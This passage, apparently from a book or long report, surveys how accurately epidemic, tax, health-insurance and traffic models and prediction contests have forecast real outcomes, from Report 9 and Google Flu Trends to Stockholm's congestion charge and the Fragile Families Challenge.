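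Infections grow as long as *R*₀*s* is above 1. With an *R*₀ of 2.5 they start to fall once 60% of people have caught the disease, but so many are infectious at that point that it goes on to reach a good many more. Dividing the first equation by the third gives *ds*/*dr* = −*R*₀*s*, so the susceptible share shrinks as exp(−*R*₀*r*). At the end nobody is infected, and the share who ever caught the disease, *z*, satisfies

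$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

Since *z* is on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess a value and refine it. Putting *z* = 1 into the right-hand side gives 0.918, putting that back in gives 0.899, and the values settle at 0.893, so about 89% of people catch the disease.

A smaller share of people is infected when some have more contacts than others. Suppose half the population has four times as many contacts as the other half, people meet in proportion to their contacts, and *R*₀ is still 2.5. The disease then infects 91% of the half with more contacts but only 45% of the other half, or 68% overall. People with more contacts catch it early, and it spreads more slowly once they are immune. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* tested forecasts of epidemics in five cities that spread through sexual networks, where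 differences in contacts are extreme. Models that did not allow for this kind of slowdown projected continued exponential growth, and one of them had an average error score above 4,000 cases near the peak in New York.

Caution also lowers the total share of people infected. With even mixing and an *R*₀ of 2.5, any infection remaining will spread again unless 60% of people are immune. People who are careful only while cases are high can therefore lower the total from 89% towards 60%, but not below it. To lower it further, they have to stay careful until a vaccine arrives.

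Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, proved that for a given *R*₀ this sort of caution never increases the total number of people infected. They also fitted models with and without it to Covid-19 deaths in 19 American states and Washington, DC, in the spring of 2020. The models with caution fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places. Ignoring caution lowered the estimate of *R*₀ in every place, typically by 1.26, and raised the estimate of the total infected, typically by three percentage points. The model without caution uses a single rate of spread for both the first weeks and the later, more careful ones, so the fitted rate falls somewhere in between. A health department that relied on it would have underestimated how fast the virus could spread at first and overestimated how many people would eventually catch it.

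### Foot-and-mouth disease in Britain, 2001

When foot-and-mouth disease broke out among British livestock in February 2001, vets took the traditional approach of banning movements and slaughtering the animals on infected farms. Several teams of modellers told the government that this would not be enough. According to *Wrong, but Useful*, they recommended slaughter within 24 hours of diagnosis on an infected farm and within 48 hours on neighbouring farms. The Imperial College team also predicted that culling would work better than vaccination. National culling began on 27 March. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* counts 2,026 infected farms and another 8,570 where the authorities culled animals as a precaution. *Parallels, differences and lessons*, a comparison with Covid-19, puts the number of animals killed to control the disease at 4.2 million.

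The models' early predictions of the national curve closely matched the later counts, but their predictions for individual farms were much less accurate. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* reports that one of the main models captured the regional pattern but identified only about 12% of the farms that reported the disease. Picking farms at random would have identified under 2%. Part of the error was chance, and part probably came from treating the landscape as uniform, so that a farm's risk depended on its distance from an infected farm and not on whether the two shared a boundary.

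In 2006 the veterinary scientist Paul Kitching and two colleagues criticised the neighbour cull as a policy based on unvalidated models. They argued that the traditional measures had put the epidemic into decline before the cull could have had much effect.

Their point about timing matters because most of the neighbouring farms would have escaped infection. David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, cited a figure of 17%, or about one in six, for those that would have caught the disease. Culling six neighbours therefore loses six farms, while leaving them alone loses the one that becomes infected and every farm further along the chain of infection. If each infected farm infects *R* others on average and *R* is below 1, the whole chain comes to 1/(1 − *R*) farms, which is ten if *R* is 0.9 and five if it is 0.8. On this rough estimate, the cull saved farms if the epidemic was growing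 or barely shrinking, but destroyed more than it saved if the epidemic was already shrinking fast.

King told a parliamentary inquiry that the critics were wrong to speak of "just a computer model", since the teams had taken incubation periods and other figures from the outbreak itself. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009) ran new simulations in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* and found that culling all the neighbouring farms would have reduced the total number of farms that lost livestock. But these simulations assumed the disputed rules for how the disease spreads, so they can't show that the rules were right. Nobody set aside districts where neighbouring farms would be spared for comparison, so the dispute is hard to settle. The models' advice to slaughter faster on infected farms was much safer, because it did not depend on knowing which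 neighbours were at risk.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google tried to measure flu without modelling contagion at all. American doctors report what share of their patients have flu-like symptoms, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) needs a week or two to publish the figures. Google had its search records the next day. Its engineers took 50 million common searches, tested how closely each had followed the CDC's figures in the past, and kept the best 45. They then fitted

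$$\ln\frac{I}{1-I} = b_0 + b_1 \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

where *Q* is the share of all searches that were on the list and *I* is the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. On held-out data from 2007 and 2008 the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009. Google revised the model, which then began to overestimate flu. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu was more than double the CDC's figure. David Lazer and three colleagues reported in "The Parable of Google Flu" (2014) that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. The average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from CDC figures that were already two weeks old.

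"The Parable of Google Flu" attributes the errors of Google Flu Trends to two causes. First, Google chose the model's search terms from 50 million candidates by how well they matched only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to fit by chance. The engineers removed searches about high-school basketball, which has the same season as flu, but less obvious winter searches could have remained. Second, Google kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related searches in 2011, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes probably led healthy people to search for flu more often. Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so nobody outside the company could check which cause mattered more.

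The model had wrongly assumed that relationships in the data would stay stable and that searches could stand in for illness. Its high score on held-out weeks didn't reveal the problem because those weeks came from before the search engine changed. Combining searches with the old CDC figures still cut the error to 0.23, lower than either achieved alone, so Google's mistake was to treat searches as a replacement for the doctors' reports. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

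### Imperial College's Report 9

The most disputed model of the Covid-19 pandemic appeared on 16 March 2020 in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Report 9. The paper compared policies for Great Britain and the United States. The team called its model a microsimulation, but it is an agent-based model because the simulated people infect one another at home, at school and at work.

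It gave three conditional predictions for Britain. If nobody did anything, about 510,000 people would die. *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* gives the range as 410,000 to 550,000. Under "mitigation", which meant isolating the sick, quarantining their households and distancing the old, deaths might fall by half and peak demand for hospital care by two-thirds. Under "suppression", in which the whole population would keep its distance and schools might close, between 5,600 and 48,000 people would die.

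Ferguson and colleagues estimated 510,000 deaths in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", so the figure was not a forecast. *COVID-19*, an article against lockdowns, nevertheless lists it among predictions that induced fear, and dates the deaths to mid-April. In the no-action run, intensive care units were full by mid-April, but daily deaths did not peak until about three months after Ferguson's paper appeared.

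Report 9's estimate of deaths could have been calculated without a simulation. The report assumed an *R*₀ of 2.4 and a death rate of 0.9% among the infected. With that *R*₀, the final-size formula gives 88% of the population infected, and 0.9% of 88% of 65 million people is about 515,000 deaths. The simulation, which modelled households and schools, had 81% infected and produced nearly the same total. Its value was in comparing policies. Its most important result was that under mitigation, which British officials were then considering, demand for hospital care would still exceed capacity many times over.

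That warning holds even if the assumption of fixed behaviour was wrong. At the peak of the no-action run, patients needed over 30 times as many intensive care beds as existed. If people's own caution had cut that peak by nine-tenths, patients would still have needed three times the existing number of beds.

The assumption that people take no precautions on their own matters far more when researchers use a no-action run to estimate what lockdowns achieved. Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports Imperial College's estimate that lockdowns saved 3.1 million lives in 11 countries by 4 May. The comparison was with a Europe in which nobody took precautions, so the estimate includes lives that voluntary precautions would have saved anyway. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used American phone records to study visits to businesses in the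 spring of 2020. They found that visits fell by 60 percentage points and that legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points.

Sweden, which never closed its shops or restaurants, is a harsher test because modellers projected deaths under the policies it had actually adopted. In April 2020, a team based largely in Sweden adapted Imperial's approach and projected at least 96,000 deaths by 1 July if nothing was done, and only about 15% fewer under the adopted policies. About 5,400 people died. The projection for the adopted policies was too high by a factor of about 15, largely because Swedes had cut their contacts much more than the rules required.

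The suppression figures are harder to judge. In the two years after the report, more than 180,000 people in the United Kingdom died with Covid-19 on their death certificates, far above the 48,000 at the top of the report's range. But in the simulation, the government reintroduced measures whenever intensive care admissions passed a set level. The real government often waited longer, and it also faced more infectious variants. The report explicitly left out the ethical and economic implications of the measures, so a minister could learn from it what it might take to keep hospitals from filling up, but not whether the measures were justified.

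### Forecasts of American deaths

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts before the outcomes were known, so they could later be compared with what happened. Over 90 teams contributed, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Every week the organisers combined the entries into a single forecast, which the CDC published.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. One was the baseline, which predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's. The scoring rule penalised wide ranges and, more heavily, ranges that missed the actual number of deaths.

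| Weeks ahead | Baseline's average error score | Scores of the models that beat it | Number that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8 | 24.9 to 34.3 | 11 |
| 4 | 70.1 | 39.9 to 65.2 | 19 |

Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at 20 weeks were three to four times their errors at one week. The baseline's error grew faster than the good models' errors, so the good models improved on the baseline only slightly at one week but by more at four.

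The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline overall, and it was the only one to beat the baseline in every state and territory. It was seldom the best forecast for a particular week and place, but it did best overall because it was almost never very inaccurate. A health department wants that consistency when it can't tell beforehand which model will do well. The best single model came close, with 37% less error than the baseline, while nine others did no better than the baseline.

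Average accuracy obscures the errors the models made when the epidemic changed direction. They generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Only seven of the 28 models included an explicit assumption that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Cases were harder to predict than deaths, because deaths follow cases by a few weeks and can be partly anticipated from them. Hong and colleagues note that the case forecasts missed the steep rise at the start of the winter 2020 wave.

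Cramer and colleagues warn against scoring models only at turning points, since that would reward a modeller who predicted a new wave every week. But governments had the most to decide at turning points, so a combined forecast that is excellent in quiet weeks is less useful to them than its average score suggests.

### Scenarios, and whether forecasting failed

A second American project, the Scenario Modeling Hub, asked teams for conditional predictions several months ahead, under assumptions such as fast or slow vaccination. In 2023 Emily Howerton and colleagues scored these projections in a way that had not been possible with Report 9. They checked how long each scenario's assumptions stayed close to what happened, and scored the models only on those weeks. The scenarios lasted 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant made them obsolete. During those weeks, the combined projection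 was more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should. So the models could project some months ahead if their assumptions about the virus and vaccination were right. Nobody could predict those conditions for long, and the assumption of a closed system failed.

In "Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed" (2020), John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner attributed the failure to poor data, wrong assumptions, results that changed greatly with small changes in the inputs, and groupthink. New York is a good example of the harm a wrong forecast can do. In March 2020 its governor, citing projections, said that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds, but fewer than 20,000 Covid-19 patients were in hospital there at any one time that spring. Expecting to run out of beds, the state told nursing homes that they could not refuse patients solely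 because they had the disease.

Critics also point to the modellers' earlier work. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* notes that in 2002 Ferguson's team estimated that BSE, or mad cow disease, would cause between 50 and 50,000 future human deaths, or up to 150,000 if sheep were also infected. The actual toll of 177 was within the main range, but a range that wide could have been of little use to officials.

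Defenders of the models reply that this is the wrong way to judge them, because a government facing a new virus has to weigh how bad things could get as well as what is most likely. They add that waiting is dangerous when infections double every three or four days, since a week's delay then means about four times as many. This argument is strong for March 2020, when the danger was large under almost any assumptions. It is weaker for the following winter. By then governments could have learned how people behaved, and judging a policy that might save a few thousand lives at great cost required fairly accurate estimates of both the lives saved and the cost.

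A fair comparison also has to include what officials would have done without a model. The news from Italy, or the sum that gives 515,000, might well have frightened them into acting, but they could not have learned from either that isolating the sick and shielding the old would fall so far short. Report 9 was probably more useful for that decision than the simple alternatives, even though its death tolls are a poor guide to what lockdowns achieved.

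### Putting caution into the models

Since the pandemic, modellers have tried two ways of dropping the assumption that behaviour is fixed. *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model* distinguishes models that take behaviour from outside data, such as phone records, from models that generate it, so that simulated people become careful when the simulated disease gets worse. The first kind uses observed behaviour, but forecasters have no data on future behaviour and usually assume that people will keep moving around as they do now.

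*Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2025) used phone data on visits to restaurants, shops and other places to forecast cases a week ahead in 42 neighbourhoods. The model was usually more accurate than versions that left out the detail on places or the effect of the seasons. Compared with holding people's movements at their early June 2020 level, using live data made the forecasts more accurate in the winter but less accurate in the summer, when New Yorkers were going out again but cases stayed low.

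*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compared three models' forecasts of deaths, up to four weeks ahead, during the first wave in nine places, including London and Jakarta. In the most successful model, susceptible people move into a cautious group as reported deaths rise and move back later. Its median error was 36% below that of a baseline that repeated the last known figure. The error was 33% below the baseline for a model that used phone data, and 17% below it for a model in which a formula lowers the rate of spread as deaths rise. About three in ten forecasts from even the best model were no better than the baseline. The phone-data model and the cautious-group model fitted the deaths in Santiago de Chile about equally well, but their estimates of *R*₀ were 4.2 and 1.9 respectively.

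Gozzi and colleagues did not score the same model without caution, so none of this shows that adding it improves a forecast. Hong and colleagues tested their own model with and without it. In their model the rate of spread is *β*₀(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of people keeping their distance. That share rises when infections make distancing worthwhile and falls when they don't. They fitted the model to 120 days of hospital data from four American states in 2020 and forecast the next three months. In Texas, Arizona and California, letting *x* vary instead of fixing it at zero cut the error by 34% to 56% at 60 days and by 31% to 50% at 90 days. In Colorado it made almost no difference at 60 days and slightly increased the error at 90, because the change of season alone was enough to produce the next wave.

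The gains in the three states are large, but they were measured against a weak baseline. With *x* at zero, the model predicted that infections would soon die away. Hong and colleagues did not try the simple baseline of repeating the latest figure. Tests of any kind are still unusual in this field. In a 2024 review of Covid-19 models that generate behaviour, cited by Hong and colleagues, 68% of the studies calibrated their model to real data but only 25% compared a forecast with what happened.

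Epidemic models that include the public's reaction are least dependable in the first months of a new outbreak, when governments most need them. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, generated artificial epidemics in which they knew how strongly people reacted, then tried to estimate this from the data. With data from the first wave only, the estimates were biased even when the model was right and the data were perfect, because people react so late that the wave is nearly over before the effect shows.

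One way round this is to derive people's reactions from a source other than the outbreak. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, gave a language model the contact diaries that French people had filled in before the pandemic. Each week they also gave it the current rules and the state of the epidemic, and it selected which of each person's contacts would still take place. A conventional epidemic model then used the remaining contacts to project hospital admissions, which were fed back to the language model for the following week.

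Mao and colleagues tested the model on 13 successive weeks in the autumn of 2020. One week ahead, it only matched the best simple statistical method. Two to four weeks ahead, its error was about half that of the same epidemic model run on phone data, and it also beat all the statistical methods. Its largest errors came in October, just before France's second lockdown, because its inputs contained no information about the coming restrictions. When the researchers supplied the policies that France later adopted, the typical error was 3% at one week and 22% at four.

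These are the best results so far for simulated caution, but there is a serious doubt about them because the language model was trained on text written after 2020 and may simply be repeating what that text said the French did. Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease, and found that hiding more clues, or revealing everything, changed little. They accept that this does not rule out repetition. They also used the system to estimate that keeping October's milder rules would have led to 46% more hospital admissions over four weeks than the lockdown did, though nobody can check that figure. The team could test the system's forecasts properly in the next epidemic by publishing them before the outcome is known.

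## Forecasts of taxes, benefits and traffic compared with outcomes

Finance ministries and transport departments use models of society every week, whereas epidemic modellers may wait years for a new chance to test theirs. These government bodies usually ask narrow questions, such as how much a higher child benefit would cost or how many drivers a toll would deter. Public accounts and traffic counts later provide at least part of the answer, so if social models are useful anywhere, they should be useful for these questions.

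### From a survey to a budget

EUROMOD, the European microsimulation model, costs a new benefit in four steps.

1. Sample: analysts take survey records of the incomes, jobs and families of several thousand households.
2. Rules: the program applies a country's tax and benefit laws to each record, first as they stand and then with the new benefit.
3. Weights: each household in the survey represents a number of similar households in the country.
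4. Totals: the program multiplies each household's result by its weight and adds them up. The difference between the two runs is the cost.

Suppose a survey covers 10,000 of a country's 4 million households, so each surveyed household represents 400. If 500 of the surveyed households qualify for a benefit of €1,000 a year, the estimate is 200,000 recipients and a cost of €200 million a year. If only 80% of those who qualify claim it, the cost falls to €160 million.

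Tax and benefit rules are public and modellers can code them almost exactly, so most errors come from other sources. According to *Quality assessment of microsimulation models. The case of EUROMOD*, modellers allow for unclaimed benefits and tax evasion only where they have evidence. The survey does not record how long people have paid into a pension or whether a doctor has certified a disability, so for most pensions and disability benefits the model copies the amounts that people reported. Updating the incomes adds another error, because modellers scaled up 2014 incomes for 2017 policies but generally left jobs and families unchanged.

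The EUROMOD team checks its totals against official figures every year and publishes the comparison for each country. This tests the model's starting point well, but it is a weak check on the model's estimates of a reform's effects. If modellers adjust the weights until the totals match, they can make those estimates less accurate. Official estimates of a reform usually come from another microsimulation, so agreement with them is little evidence of accuracy. When Paola De Agostini, John Hills and Holly Sutherland compared EUROMOD's British results with those of two other models, they traced most of the differences to assumptions that the users had chosen.

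### When taxpayers react

A static model like EUROMOD can make a tax rise look much more profitable than it is. Suppose 1,000 taxpayers each have 10,000 of income taxed at 40%, and the rate rises to 50%. If nobody reacts, revenue goes from 4.0 million to 5.0 million, a gain of 1.0 million. If taxed income falls by 5%, because people work less or find ways to avoid the tax, revenue is only 4.75 million and the gain is 0.75 million. In general,

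$$\text{gain} = B\,[\,t_1(1-x) - t_0\,]$$

where *B* is the income taxed before the rise, *t*₀ and *t*₁ are the old and new rates, and *x* is the share of that income that disappears. A 5% reaction removes a quarter of the gain, and a 20% reaction removes all of it.

Britain made this change in April 2010, for income above £150,000. The Treasury's forecast had allowed for taxpayers' reactions, but in 2012 the tax authority concluded that the higher rate was raising £1 billion a year or less, under half of the forecast amount. High earners had moved at least £16 billion of income into the year before the rise. That made the first year's receipts unusually low, so the authority's estimate of the lasting gain was uncertain.

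### American health insurance

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, models health insurance with a microsimulation that includes estimates of how individuals and employers respond to prices. CBO and the staff of a congressional tax committee used it to estimate the cost of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which expanded Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and subsidised private insurance sold through new marketplaces. CBO later compared two of its forecasts of the main subsidies with actual spending.

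| Forecast made in | Error for 2014 and 2015 together | Error for 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | 14% too high | 43% too high |
| May 2013 | 14% too low | 29% too high |

CBO describes the forecasts for the first two years as close and those for 2016 as much too high. By 2013 its analysts had three more years of data and knew that the Supreme Court had let states refuse the Medicaid expansion, but their error for the first two years was as large as before. CBO attributes the errors mainly to the economy and to the reactions of people and employers, and less to court rulings and later changes in the law.

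The largest error was in the forecast for the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. In March 2015 CBO projected that they would have 21 million customers in 2016, according to KFF's *Assessing ACA Marketplace Enrollment*. It later cut the figure to 13 million, and KFF expected just over 10 million by the end of the year. CBO wrote in *Federal Subsidies Under the Affordable Care Act for Health Insurance Coverage* (2017) that enrollment was lower than projected partly because fewer employers than expected stopped insuring their staff.

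That mistake barely affected the forecast of how many people would be insured, because the workers concerned had insurance either way. CBO projected in 2010 that 92% of people under 65 would have insurance in 2016, and in 2013 it projected 89%. The actual figure was 90%, up from 83% in 2013, so a forecast of no change would have been seven percentage points too low.

For 2014 and 2015, CBO's original estimate was much closer to the outcome than those of the government's Medicare and Medicaid actuaries, the RAND Corporation and the Lewin Group, a consultancy. For 2016 it was about as far off as their average. Overall, the forecasts predicted fairly well how many people would gain insurance, but predicted the cost poorly after the first two years. CBO also estimated that the whole Act would reduce the deficit, but nobody can check this because the Act's effects can't be separated from the rest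 of the budget.

### How a traffic model predicts the effect of a charge

To a traffic modeller, a road charge is one more cost of a trip. West, Börjesson and Engelson (2016), in *Forecasting effects of congestion charges*, describe Sweden's national model, Sampers. From travel surveys, its builders estimated how many trips people make for work, school, leisure and other purposes, where they go, and how they choose between driving and the alternatives. In the simplest version of such a model, the share who drive is

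$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda (c_{\text{car}} - c_{\text{bus}})}}$$

where *c* is the cost of each option, including the value of the traveller's time, and *λ* measures how strongly people respond to a difference in cost. If driving and the bus cost the same, half of the travellers drive. With *λ* at 0.2 per euro, a charge of €3 lowers that to 35%.

The program then sends each driver along the cheapest route, where the cost of a route is

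$$U = \alpha T + \beta D + C$$

Here *T* is the travel time, *D* is the distance and *C* is the charge. *α* is what an hour is worth to the driver, and *β* is the cost of driving a kilometre. Suppose a driver can pay a €1.50 charge or take a free route that is ten minutes slower and uses 50 cents more fuel. The charged route costs €1 more overall and saves ten minutes, so drivers who value an hour at more than €6 will take it.

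With fewer cars on the charged roads, traffic moves faster, so some drivers return. If the time saved is worth €1, the share who drive rises from 35% to 40%. The program feeds the new travel times back into the first stage and repeats the calculation until the results stop changing, usually after about four rounds.

### Three road charges

In January 2006, Stockholm began a seven-month trial of charging drivers to cross a ring around its inner city, and it made the charge permanent in 2007. Gothenburg followed in 2013. In January 2025, New York began charging most drivers up to $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street.

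| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm: traffic across the ring | −16% | −20% |
| Stockholm: public transport passengers | +6% | +4% to +5% |
| Gothenburg: rush-hour traffic across the ring | −11% | −12% |
| Gothenburg: travel time saved on selected roads | 14.0% | 14.6% |
| Gothenburg: crossings free because the driver had paid within the hour | 30% | 45% |
| New York: vehicles entering the zone in the first year | about −13% | −11% |
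| New York: revenue in the first year | $500 million | over $550 million |

The Stockholm figures come from *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014). Eliasson led the team that designed the charge, and his accounts differ. *The Stockholm congestion charging system* (Eliasson, 2007) gave a forecast fall of 20% to 25% and an outcome of about 22%. *The role of volume-delay functions in forecasting and evaluating congestion charging schemes* (2015) found that the model overestimated the effect on traffic. These forecasts may come from different versions of the model or the charge. It is unclear which one to score, so the four-point miss in the table is only a rough measure of the model's accuracy.

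The model's forecasts were far more accurate than expert judgement or residents' own predictions. Several experts thought the forecasts unrealistic, and the modellers themselves doubted that traffic would fall so much. Residents' answers about how they would change their travel implied a fall of 5% to 10%, but private car trips fell by about 30%. Most drivers did not notice that they had cut back.

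The model was much worse at predicting travel times. A queue at a bridge can stretch back through several junctions and delay drivers who are not going to the bridge. Sampers did not model this effect, so its forecasts missed the improvement on roads well outside the ring. Inside the ring, they understated the reduction in delays by 34%. The team knew about the problem and designed the charge around traffic at the worst bottlenecks instead. Eliasson argues that a perfect forecast would probably not have changed the scheme. That is plausible for a simple ring, but a city using the model to decide whether a charge was worthwhile would have underestimated the main benefit.

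*Stockholm charge has immediate positive impact*, an early report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, put income 20% to 30% below expectations and attributed the shortfall to an unexpectedly large fall in traffic. The drop in traffic can explain only part of this. If officials had planned for their target of 10% to 15% less traffic, a fall of 22% would have reduced income by only about a tenth.

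West and colleagues produced their seemingly excellent forecasts for Gothenburg with a version of the model updated after the event, and had to adjust their estimates of how drivers value time to fit what drivers did. The original forecasters had neither advantage. The model also underestimated how many drivers would make a round trip within an hour and pay once. The charge was mainly meant to raise money, and income per crossing would be about a fifth lower with 55% of crossings paying instead of 70%.

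In New York, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the toll zone in the first year, a fall of 11%. It had forecast a fall of 17% with a $15 toll and about 13% with the $9 toll that the state adopted. The measured fall depends on the baseline, which was October 2023, adjusted for the season, according to a presentation published by the Transportation Research Board. In the same presentation, the reduction ranged from 8% to 14%, which includes the forecast for the $9 toll. The MTA stopped maintaining the comparison after the first year.

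*New York, MTA say first year of congestion pricing is a success* gives the revenue forecast as $500 million a year. According to CiTTi Magazine, the MTA had collected $573.1 million in tolls by the end of October and spent $105.3 million running the system, which left $467.8 million after ten months. Revenue was therefore ahead of the forecast pace, partly because slightly more drivers than forecast kept entering the tolled area.

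The number of vehicles entering the zone is an indirect measure of the outcome, because the toll was meant to reduce congestion as well as raise money. The MTA reported that weekday traffic in the zone was 4% faster in the first year. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an independent analysis from October, found that entries had fallen below their first-year level but that measures of speed conflicted. The city's figures for yellow taxis showed slower traffic, the state's before-and-after figures showed faster traffic, and a study using Google Maps estimated that traffic was faster than it would have been without the toll.

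Assessments for New York's congestion pricing projected dirtier air near highways outside the zone, such as the Cross Bronx Expressway, as trucks and cars went round Manhattan. But in August 2026 the city's health department reported no increase in pollution there (Warren, 2026, *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*). Air quality had been improving for nearly two decades, so a small amount of extra pollution could have gone unnoticed. People had similar fears in Stockholm, but traffic on the outer ring roads did not grow as they expected. Eliasson attributes these fears to a habit of treating the number of trips as fixed, so that every driver who avoids the charge must drive somewhere else, but many shopping and leisure trips in Stockholm disappeared.

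### New roads and railways

Forecasts for new railways have a much worse record. In 2005 Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecasts with traffic for 210 projects in 14 countries. The rail forecasts were too high by an average of 106%, so a typical line carried about half of the expected passengers. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20% in either direction. In 2020 Greg Erhardt and colleagues published a larger, American-led study of nearly 1,300 road projects. Traffic was 6% below forecast on average, and the typical forecast was off by 17%.

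Flyvbjerg attributes the rail errors mainly to strategic optimism, in which promoters who want money for their project choose assumptions that make it look busy. The errors were mostly in the same direction, and Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found no improvement over thirty years, although honest forecasters should have improved with better data and methods. Don Pickrell reached a similar conclusion about ten American transit projects in 1989.

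Oddgeir Osland and Arvid Strand objected in 2010 that a pattern of errors cannot reveal anyone's intentions. In 2013 Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed how honest forecasts could produce the same bias. Suppose 100 proposed railways would each carry 10,000 passengers a day. Forecasters expect 12,000 for half of them and 8,000 for the rest, so they are right on average. If the government builds only the 50 with the higher forecasts, every line it opens will carry 2,000 fewer passengers a day than predicted.

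Selection of this kind must explain some of the bias. But honest errors would have to be enormous for selection alone to produce forecasts that were double the outcome. Incentives probably matter too, as the record on roads suggests. West and colleagues cite several studies in which forecasts for toll roads were too high, which Robert Bain attributed to optimism about revenue. Forecasts for free roads, which don't need to raise revenue, tended to be too low, probably in part because modellers assumed fixed behaviour, when a faster road encourages people to make extra trips. In studies by Morten Welde and James Odeck, however, forecasts for toll roads were fairly accurate, possibly because outsiders had scrutinised them for years.

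### Conditions for accuracy

The model of Stockholm's congestion charge came close to the actual outcome, even though the charge cut traffic to levels last seen in the 1970s. Its builders had plenty of data on how drivers choose between time and money, and the charge gave drivers another choice of that kind. CBO had much less evidence for predicting whether American employers would stop insuring their staff, because there was little precedent. Even a familiar response may not carry over to a later change. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that when Stockholm and Gothenburg later raised their charges, traffic responded less than it had when the charges began.

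Short horizons improve accuracy more reliably. Both CBO forecasts were worse for 2016 than for the two years before, and the Stockholm comparison covers a single year in which jobs, petrol prices and car ownership together would have changed traffic by less than 1%. A railway may open ten years after its forecast, by which time bus routes, fuel prices and where people work may all have changed. The forecaster has to treat the city as a closed system throughout.

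Repeated correction of forecasts is the easiest condition for a government to create. EUROMOD's modellers can check their results against official totals every year, and CBO updates its model with new surveys and court rulings. A railway's promoters usually forecast once and have left the project by the time the line opens. Flyvbjerg proposes adjusting each new forecast by the average error of similar past projects. On his figures, a ministry that receives a forecast of 10,000 passengers a day for a new line should plan for about 5,000 unless the promoter can show why this line will be different.

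## Prediction contests on life outcomes, social trends and armed conflict

A forecast of a toll or a tax usually comes from one team, so a bad result may mean that the outcome was unpredictable or that the team chose a poor method. A good result can also mislead, because researchers choose which outcomes, data and measures of accuracy to publish. In a prediction contest, the organisers make those choices. They give everyone the same data and the same outcomes to predict, then score every entry with the same formula against results the entrants have not seen. Salganik and colleagues call this the common task method. Good predictions in such a contest cannot be the result of overfitting, and if hundreds of entrants using many different methods predict badly, it is hard to blame any one researcher or technique.

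A contest winner's score is usually a little too high because it partly reflects luck, unless the organisers test the winner again on fresh data. If 160 people each guess ten coin tosses, for example, the best of them will probably get at least nine right by chance. A disappointing winning score is therefore more convincing, since the true accuracy is probably slightly worse.

### American children at fifteen

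In 2017, Salganik and colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The 160 teams that submitted valid entries received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen.

The best entries had a holdout R-squared of about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, such as going hungry or being unable to pay bills. They scored about 0.05 on the other four outcomes, which were the child's grit (perseverance), eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training. A model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the winners and better than many other entries.

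The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For each outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, so averaging the entries barely helped. The entries also failed on the same families, with the largest errors for children with unusually high or low grades and for families that had been through an eviction or a layoff. These include many of the families a social worker would most want to find in advance.

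Real forecasting would have been even harder. The entrants could study how childhood circumstances related to adolescent outcomes in families of the same generation, but an agency assessing today's nine-year-olds has to learn from older children and assume that those relationships have not changed.

Researchers had published more than 750 articles based on these data, and Salganik and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile that work with the poor predictions. One possibility is that researchers understand children's lives poorly, if understanding is judged by the ability to predict. A second is that prediction is the wrong test, because people can also gain understanding by describing groups accurately or measuring the effects of causes. Third, existing knowledge may be correct but incomplete because it lacks a theory of why lives are hard to predict.

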